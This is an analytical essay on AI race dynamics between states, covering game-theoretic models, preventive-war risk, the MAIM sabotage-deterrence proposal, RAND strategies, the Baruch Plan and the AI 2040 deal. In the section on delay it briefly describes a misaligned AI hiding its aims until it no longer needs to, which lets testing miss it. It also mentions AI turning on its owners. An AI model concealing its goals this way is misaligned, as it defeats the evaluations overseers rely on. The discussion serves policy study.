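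### Whether states are in a prisoner's dilemma

People who think an international race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this for states by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, but the formula has no term for a disaster that would hit both countries.

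Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, include such disasters in their analysis and reach the opposite conclusion. Shortly before the paper appeared, a US congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence before China. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence: the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating, for three reasons.

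- A rival that expects a decisive defeat has a reason to attack before it happens. It may hold back if it thinks it can still win, but then the race is too close for the leader to spare any time for safety.
- Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for other countries to keep up. Such rapid growth would also leave the least time to work out how to control it.
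- The few people in charge of a system that could defeat any foreign army would have the same advantage over their own courts, parliament and voters.

The second point is the most original. A supporter of racing cannot easily reply that progress will be gradual and therefore manageable, because gradual progress would let China catch up, leaving no decisive advantage to race for. The argument is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but ordinary military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this and do not object to countries competing for a general lead in technology.

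Given these dangers, they describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their example uses these payoffs:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and that if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent. An agreement could therefore work even if the means of checking it were far from perfect. But this depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back, and if it were 11, no amount of confidence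 would be enough.

Katzke and Futerman's other example shows how a rational government could still decide to race. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. They will choose the 10 percent risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even if American leaders cared only about their own country's survival.

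How bad a disaster looks therefore matters as much as how much the rivals trust each other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a disaster must be before states would stop racing. Based on surveys of experts, they put the chance that racing ends in disaster at 15 percent. In a simplified version of their model, two equally capable states value victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −C. A state that races is sure to beat one that pauses.

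If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from a disaster on a scale where victory is worth 1. This is less than 0.5 only if C is above about 2.3. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma below that value and a trust dilemma above it. If the other state is already racing, joining is better at any value of C, because the risk of disaster is 15 percent either way and joining gives an even chance of winning.

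The full model has two further outcomes. In the first, both governments fear disaster enough, and one is far enough ahead, that both pause without needing to trust each other. In the second, the leader pauses because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway, while the laggard fears disaster less and races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium at present, but that the room is growing as experts and the public become more worried. They base this mainly on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what the American and Chinese leaderships believe. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

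In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that a race would be dangerous, because a country that starts one might be overtaken, set off a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each believe they were stronger and be willing to fight. A race would also take time away from safety research and make rivals less willing to cooperate on it.

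Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about a lasting ban on superintelligence than Katzke and Futerman, who expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that other countries could easily see. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. The least careful developer could then determine what happens to everyone. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, and the people running several of them dismissed safety concerns. Rendall and colleagues therefore put more weight on joint safety research, so that whoever builds superintelligence first is more likely to know how to control it.

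### The case for keeping a lead

The formula D/e also supports a case for racing, because a leader far enough ahead has time to take full precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of it for extra safety work during the intelligence explosion. A country a year ahead could spend nine months on safety and still finish first, but one two weeks ahead could hardly pause.

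Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make an agreement easier to reach. As Amadori and colleagues describe the plan, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. China would accept limits on AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty without such a lead "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay from August 2026, quotes and disputes this view. Dario Amodei had a similar aim in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through AI and then, with luck, make its advantage last.

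Another argument for staying ahead is that holding back could let someone worse win the race. Suppose a careful developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 30 percent chance. If the careless one will carry on regardless, the careful one triples the danger by stopping. Even a safe system could do great harm if a dictatorship controlled it and used it to stay in power forever. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

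These are good reasons not to give up a lead, but weaker reasons to speed up to gain one. The example of the careful and careless developers assumes that the careless one would act the same whatever its rival did. If the careful developer's progress frightened the careless one into cutting corners, and the careful one then did the same to stay ahead, both risks would rise and the figures of 10 and 30 percent would no longer apply.

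Measures that widen a lead can also increase enmity. Suppose the United States doubled its lead over China from 0.2 to 0.4 by restricting China's supply of chips, and the dispute doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1. The ratio of lead to enmity, D/e, would still be 0.4, so the leader would be no safer than before. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a wider lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

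Whoever leads the race must also be willing to use up some of that lead by slowing down. Even if the United States is a year ahead, a company that is only two weeks ahead of another American company has little freedom to slow down unless the government makes them both do so. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe. They also think Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much, because the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack and then persuade or force China to accept its terms. A government that won the race could also use its monopoly on superintelligence to become a dictatorship itself.

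A leader that already has a comfortable margin and a firm plan for using it could therefore make the transition safer. The argument is much weaker for a government that would first have to speed up to gain such a margin and has not committed to slowing down afterwards.

### Evidence from past races and from games

Past arms races suggest that states often overestimate the rivals they are racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to discourage the Americans from competing. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000.

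Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Reliable information sometimes has the opposite effect. Argentina and Brazil could build nuclear weapons but have not joined a race in which they would obviously be far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it, and each decision also had other causes. Still, the missile race shows that secrecy can make a race worse, which the 2013 model does not predict.

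It is also unclear whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to it, although President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States created almost all of the story of such a race. American policy has also been inconsistent, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell some highly capable chips to China. However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A nervous American government might mistake this company's plan for a national programme. China might then start racing because it believed the United States already was.

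Researchers also study AI races through games in which people play governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws lessons from one such game, Intelligence Rising. Players, whether companies or countries, almost always had to coordinate to reach a good outcome, despite strong incentives to compete. Theft was one of the most common events across the games, with state players stealing rivals' algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). This makes a lead risky to rely on, because a thief could erase a year's advantage in a day.

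Results like these depend heavily on the game's rules, because the designer decides how dangerous advanced AI is, how often a theft succeeds and what an agreement achieves. If the designer makes unsafe AI very likely to cause a catastrophe, players who fail to coordinate will usually lose, whether or not the same is true of the real world. Players also know that nobody will die if they gamble. Games are therefore a poor guide to how likely an outcome is, but they can reveal moves that planners had overlooked. In the Intelligence Rising games, for example, countries that were losing the race regularly turned to military force. According to the designers, without a treaty protecting other countries' independence, a country outside the leader's alliance could see the new AI system as a threat to its existence.

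## How a growing lead invites preventive attack

Real governments, like the losing players in Intelligence Rising, might turn to force if they expected a rival's AI to leave them defenceless. They would have to strike before the rival became too strong to attack, so they would be acting on a forecast.

### How a small lead could become decisive

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, lets its holder overrule all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition that also requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely. Nuclear weapons make such an advantage hard to gain, because a country with a much weaker economy and army can still destroy its attacker's cities. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways AI might remove that threat. It might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, so that an attacker could destroy them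 all at once, or help build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that either would work, because the defender could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

An intelligence explosion could make a decisive advantage more likely by turning a constant lead in time into a growing lead in capability. Suppose a rival reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. If capability grows tenfold a year, the leader is always about 3.2 times (10^0.5) as capable as its rival.

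Now suppose growth is hyperbolic, the kind that climbs towards a vertical line. If the power p in the growth equation is 2, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before that line. When the leader has t years left, the rival has t + 0.5, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

(t + 0.5)/t = 1 + 0.5/t

| Leader's time left | Leader's capability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 2 times |
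| 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 6 times |
| 0.05 years (about 18 days) | 11 times |

The rival is still six months behind in every row. For most of the period it is better off than under steady growth, and the gap passes 3.2 only about twelve weeks before the end. A government watching the gap would therefore get little warning.

Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a lower limit, which would keep the lead finite, but the lead could still be very large. If each generation took three months and was five times as capable as the last, a six-month lag would amount to two generations, and the lead would settle at 25 times.

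It is much less clear how useful such a gap would be in a war. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more doubtful in *Against racing to AGI*, suggesting that a country with AI at level 30 on some scale might dominate a country at level 15, but not one at level 29. They also cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who infer from earlier technologies that armies are slow to turn inventions into dominance. If military strength depends on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, an elevenfold software lead that lasts 18 days would end before factories had delivered much. Cyberattacks are an exception because they don't need factories.

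A rival could also shorten its lag by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would keep out a determined and well-resourced state. AI companies are at about level 2 or 3. Without breaking into anything, a rival can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. If theft and distillation cut the lag from six months to one, then at 0.1 years from the line the leader would be 1.8 times as capable as its rival instead of 6 times. The rival would still need enough chips and skill to use a stolen model. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but they agree that the spread of technology might preserve the balance.

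### Why a promise of restraint may not be believed

Even a leader with no wish to conquer anyone would have trouble convincing its rivals of that. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would accept today fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it.

In a simple example, a rising state and a declining state dispute something worth 100, of which 10 comes this year. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning it all and loses 10 from the fighting, so each expects 40. A lasting even split would give each 50. But next year the rising state will be strong enough to take the remaining 90, so if the declining state waits, it will get at most 10, even if the rising state lets it have everything this year. The declining state therefore does better by attacking now, although both would have preferred the lasting split.

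Fearon and Robert Powell developed this explanation of war. Patell and Guest cite Powell to support the point that a shift in power can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims. Better intelligence-gathering would not solve the problem in the example, because the declining state is right about what will happen. An intelligence explosion could make the shift larger and faster than any that states have faced before.

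Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. Governments often rely on public pledges because breaking one damages their reputation, but other countries could do little to punish a state that had outgrown them all, and American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary. Spending heavily to show good faith would not help either, because a state that planned to conquer its rivals would be willing to spend just as much as a peaceful one. It would gain even more from being left alone until it was ready. The United States could instead place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. This would give it a reason to keep the promise, but the assets would have to be worth more than everything it could gain from domination.

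The leading country's intentions can also change. A rival that trusted one president would have to trust the next, and might reasonably fear that overwhelming power would make any president more aggressive.

A more ambitious approach is to make conquest impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. No developer can yet make a system refuse reliably. The rival would also want proof that the United States had no secret systems, and that each system would make the successors it helped to build refuse as well. Refusing to design weapons might not be enough, since ordinary scientific research can lead to weapons.

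However, a rival may not need complete reassurance to hold off from attacking. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, an 80 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then destroy the rival's independence. Multiplied together, these give about a 38 percent chance that the rival loses its independence. If it rates the harm of that loss at 100 and the harm to itself of a preventive attack that was sure to work at 35, it should attack. If pledges, diplomacy and technical limits reduced the last of the three chances to 60 percent, the total would fall to 29 percent, and the rival should wait. Patell and Guest's most useful point is that such measures could prevent a war with a rival that had doubts, even if they would fail against one certain it would lose its independence.

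Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars before when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But they add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, may be unable to destroy a foreign AI programme, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

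Transparency measures would help a government manage its own companies, but the evidence they reveal could alarm a foreign government. That alarm need not depend on what the American government is doing. After DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

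### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If rivals are likely to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, it might be better to agree on the rules. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a scheme of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. It works in four steps:

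1. Each major power spies on the others' AI projects. Frontier data centres are hard to hide because they are huge and give off a great deal of heat, and most AI companies have weak security.
2. The main trigger for action is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Research by people with AI assistants, which is how companies work today, doesn't count.
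3. A power that sees a rival approaching this point responds with increasing force. It could begin with cyberattacks, then cut off the supply of chips or sabotage equipment, and finally fire conventional missiles at data centres and the power stations that supply them.
4. Since every power expects its rivals to do this, none can count on completing a bid for dominance. Each therefore has a reason to hold back, or to accept inspections that show it is holding back.

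*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes how governments could keep the scheme stable by discussing in advance which actions would provoke which response, and by not protecting their data centres so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing to race. Inspections could later supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would last some years, until governments had built something easier to verify.

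Wildeford and Delaney emphasise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, so it has to know who attacked, whereas under MAIM a state disables a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this makes the scheme less demanding, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

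But the threat of disabling a project may not deter a state from pursuing it. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose dominance is worth 100, the project costs 5, and sabotage would stop it nine times out of ten. The state expects to gain 10 and spend 5, so it goes ahead. Unless the saboteur threatened further punishment, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter the state.

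Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced anyway. Protecting a project from sabotage would take money and time, and a state that did this while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but slowing a rival is much less than the stable balance that the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

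### Would mutual sabotage be stable?

MAIM depends on seeing what a rival is doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that this is harder than its designers admit. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether it is serving customers or running a million AI researchers. A spy with stolen files might measure a company's progress no more precisely than METR did with Anthropic's cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but poor visibility is a bigger problem for a plan that relies on timely sabotage.

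Unclear red lines add to the problem. Even full automation would be an unclear line, because a company could keep a few people to approve whatever the machines proposed. It could also cross the line so gradually that its own staff disagreed about the date. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which proposes an alternative to MAIM based on mutual restraint, finds no obvious threshold at which a state should act.

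Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Courts also apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. If talks failed, the rival would learn from a mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far. However, both sides would notice if a cyberattack took down the American power grid, while a company's move from nearly automated to fully automated research might leave no visible trace. One government could therefore punish another for crossing a line that the other sincerely believed it had respected.

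Sabotage also requires a manageable number of targets. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there could be hundreds, spread over a wide area. Destroying one data centre would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, and better algorithms could let a project continue on fewer chips. Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument for now, because frontier training still requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware that depends on fragile supply chains. Their argument would weaken during a software-driven explosion, because each doubling of efficiency halves the hardware a given task needs.

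*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that deterrence also requires a stage of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before it is too late. If a recursion led to superintelligence within days or weeks, no such stage would exist. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the interval at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if it proved shorter. Chan and colleagues' estimate of a seventeen-month climb supports that range. But a government that waited for clear evidence could lose a year of that time, and one that chose an earlier red line would have to threaten force over research that companies are already doing.

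The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could escalate. Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor intelligence could attack too early, and they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. In a crisis, each side could easily believe it was the one defending itself. A country whose data centres had just gone offline could retaliate against its rival's data centres or other targets, and it might mistake an accidental power failure for the start of an attack. A direct channel for reporting AI incidents would help with accidents, but not with deliberate strikes.

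Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some countries might skip the early steps. A state such as Russia, with a weak AI industry and a large nuclear arsenal, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They see this as a reason to keep AI projects open to sabotage. But a data centre that a foreign government can disable is also easier for criminals and terrorists to attack, and weak security makes it easier for them to steal the model.

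MAIM is plausible as a prediction that great powers will spy on each other's AI projects and sometimes disrupt them, but much weaker as a stable substitute for an agreement. It requires states to settle red lines and share information, which they are likely to do only through an agreement. Some proposals therefore use the threat of force to back up a deal. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky called on the members of an international moratorium to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, countries deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction" while also making all AI research public. Public research would remove much of the guesswork that MAIM depends on.

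### Keeping options open

The research organisation RAND suggests that the United States should not commit to any one plan yet, because too much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Jack Clark of Anthropic summarises in the newsletter *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), calls for the government to spend now on what it would need under several different plans. This includes monitoring of AI systems and computing power at home and abroad, technology to verify possible agreements, national security agencies that can use AI well, and emergency plans.

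At one extreme, one plan is for the United States to lead AI development and suppress everyone else's. It could also develop superintelligence jointly with China, seek a verifiable worldwide halt, or leave safety to markets and competition. As a last resort, it would build scattered, self-sufficient settlements where some people might survive. According to Clark, the choice depends on five uncertainties.

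| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be too dangerous to be worth the benefits? | Buy time and build defences | Faster development is easier to justify |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and use advanced AI | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Negotiate limits | Only coercion can impose them |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense if the United States can keep its lead | No country can dictate terms |
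| Can controls on technology stop AI programmes? | Forcible prevention is possible | Others can press ahead while some hold back |

MAIM assumes both that AI could give one country a decisive advantage and that rivals could stop each other's programmes. Without the first condition, rivals would have little reason to risk a war over AI, and without the second, the threat of sabotage would be empty. RAND also describes an option called deterrence, in which the United States would halt its own frontier development above certain thresholds and then use every means available to prevent foreign programmes from crossing them, destroying those programmes if necessary. Under MAIM, by contrast, rivals can go on developing AI as long as none makes a bid for dominance. RAND's version would give other countries less reason to fear American superintelligence, but it would require the United States to be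 ready to attack a nuclear power over work that it had only just given up itself.

Putting off the choice is sensible while the answers are so uncertain, and most of the abilities on RAND's list would be useful under almost any of them. But a worldwide halt becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait, as algorithms improve and more countries learn to build advanced systems. Some preparations could also worry the rivals they are meant to restrain, since a government that can monitor and disable foreign AI programmes has part of what it needs to dominate its rivals. Clark describes present American policy as mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes or seatbelts.

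Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. One of its main recommendations is to make the AI industry more resilient. A strike on a resilient industry would achieve less, so it would tempt an attacker less. But resilience would also make the sabotage that MAIM relies on less effective, which could leave a frightened rival with a choice between accepting defeat and starting a larger war.

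## What states would have to agree on, and what they have agreed

A deal with the leading state would give a frightened rival a better option than defeat or war. Both sides would have to expect to do better under the deal than by racing, and they would need some way to stop a third country from overtaking them while they held back.

### What makes an agreement possible

Enemies can cooperate when they fear the same outcome. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear escalation and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Both thought a launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating. In AI, the equivalent would be a catastrophe that American or Chinese systems might cause by accident, or that terrorists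 might cause by using those systems.

Even if both sides fear a disaster, each will compare a deal with what it expects to gain by racing. Suppose control of superintelligence is worth 100, and a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. If the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning a race that ends safely, it expects 56 from racing and its rival expects 24. A deal that removed the risk of disaster would leave an extra 20 to share. An even split would still fail, because the leader would get 50 instead of 56. Any split that gave the leader between 56 and 76 would make both better off.

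Overconfidence can make a deal impossible. If both sides put the risk of disaster at 20 percent, but the leader thinks it would win 80 percent of the safe races and the rival thinks it would win half of them, the leader will want at least 64 out of 100 and the rival at least 40, which is more than there is to share. If convincing evidence of danger led both to raise their estimate of the risk to 30 percent, their demands would fall to 56 and 35, and a deal would be possible again.

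The two countries would also have to deal with latecomers. They could control something that every latecomer needs, such as advanced chips, or offer other countries a share of the benefits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied mainly on offering benefits. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The treaty didn't fully succeed, mainly because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left. Most other countries have kept their promise.

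### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons by agreement failed. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, around ten of them. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

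Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and would work out controls separately. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

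Each side asked the other to take the first big risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after disposing of those bombs, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so a fairer offer might have failed too.

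An AI deal would have some advantages over Baruch's. Neither the United States nor China has superintelligence yet, so both could stop at the same time, and neither would have to hand over a finished weapon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points out another difference in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview. Superintelligence might turn on its owner or enable a president to become a dictator at home, and nuclear weapons are unlikely to do either. The leader therefore has selfish reasons to hold back that President Truman didn't have.

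In other ways, AI is harder to govern than atomic weapons were in 1946. AI models, unlike uranium mines, can be stolen by copying them. Private companies also own most of the technology and expect to make a great deal of money from it, whereas atomic bombs had no commercial market.

### The bargain in *AI 2040*

The most detailed proposal for such a deal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, how an American president sees an intelligence explosion coming in the late 2020s and persuades China to help prevent it. The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast, and Kokotajlo says its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own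 interests, even when that means trying to thwart it.

The deal has four main parts:

1. **Slower progress.** The two governments ban rapid explosions driven by automated AI research. They set a ceiling on how capable new AI systems may be and raise it together.
2. **Open research.** Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI, including their training methods and the values they try to give each system. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
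3. **Wide access.** Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly.
4. **Reversibility.** If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since it began.

Slower progress and open research would do much to spread access, because rivals can catch up more easily when the leader advances more slowly and publishes its methods. Publication would also make cheating easier to spot. The two governments would let each other inspect their data centres, but each would keep regulating its own companies.

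| | Gives up | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its lead, its companies' research secrets and its freedom to race | Assurance that China won't overtake it in secret, and a lower risk of losing control of its own AI or its democracy |
| China | Its own secrets and its hope of winning outright | A tie in a race that it is currently losing |
| Other countries | The freedom to build advanced AI without oversight | Access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth |

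Without reversibility, a failed deal could be worse than no deal. Suppose a country signs in 2029, when it is a year away from superintelligence. By 2033 it has far more chips, and Kokotajlo thinks it might need only a month. If the deal collapsed then, the race would restart at a much more dangerous speed. The plan therefore suggests designing new chips to stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them without firing missiles at an American or Chinese city.

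In the story, the deal starts with two countries and grows within a year or two into a "Consortium" that includes every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Alexander describes the smaller members as observers who do not really vote. He thinks their consent isn't strictly necessary, because few of them could do much with AI alone. That is probably too dismissive of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies make advanced chips or the machines and materials needed to produce them.

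The deal also has to cover growth. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America's would have grown about nine times as much as China's after ten years, which would give China a new reason to fear conquest. In the story, countries cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting the number of permits for chips and robots. Governments pay the proceeds to their citizens, which matters because only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. These growth rates far exceed any in history, and a deal could make sense at much lower ones. But if AI produced less wealth, there would be less to share with countries that might otherwise stay outside the deal.

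### Why superintelligence arrives in 2040

In the story, the deal delays superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. The two countries allow AI capabilities to rise through the early 2030s, then hold them for several years at about the level of the best human experts. Companies keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. Around 2040, governments trust the resulting systems enough to give them the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon after. Alexander admits that this last step comes so quickly mainly to keep the story moving, and says that people should wait until 2100 if the systems ask for that long.

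Kokotajlo thinks a delay of a few months would be far too short. A capable, misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so ordinary testing could miss the worst faults. Developers might also have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence. Kokotajlo isn't sure that ten years would be enough if only humans did the research.

Alexander gives four reasons for not waiting much longer than a decade or two.

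- Agreements break down. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and it expired in 2026.
- A country might hide about 1.5 percent of its own AI chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on that scale would need more than a decade to reach an explosion, but it would get there eventually.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a small laboratory might one day be able to do what now takes a giant data centre.
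- Other dangers that advanced AI might help to prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, add up over time.

The first three arguments concern how long a deal can be relied on, and they determine the length of the delay more than any estimate of how hard alignment is. If alignment took 30 years, the plan would allow the pause to continue, but under steadily worse conditions. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if the deal happens. He considers that better than the present course, in which he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people.

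### Whether the two governments would want it

Kokotajlo believes China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously now and think that time is on their side. He expects them to change their minds if they see more accidents or realise that America's advantage in chips will keep it ahead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the chip advantage will persuade them. It puts America's lead in AI models at about eight months but lists many technologies in which China leads, including batteries, power stations and industrial robots. A confident, rising country might not think it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid decline.

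One of the plan's authors replied that a stronger China would make the United States keener on a deal, since whoever is falling behind has more reason to want one. That is true if both governments agree on who is falling behind. If the United States looks at its lead in models while China looks at its lead in factories, each may expect to win, like the two overconfident states whose demands added up to 104. Kokotajlo himself thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

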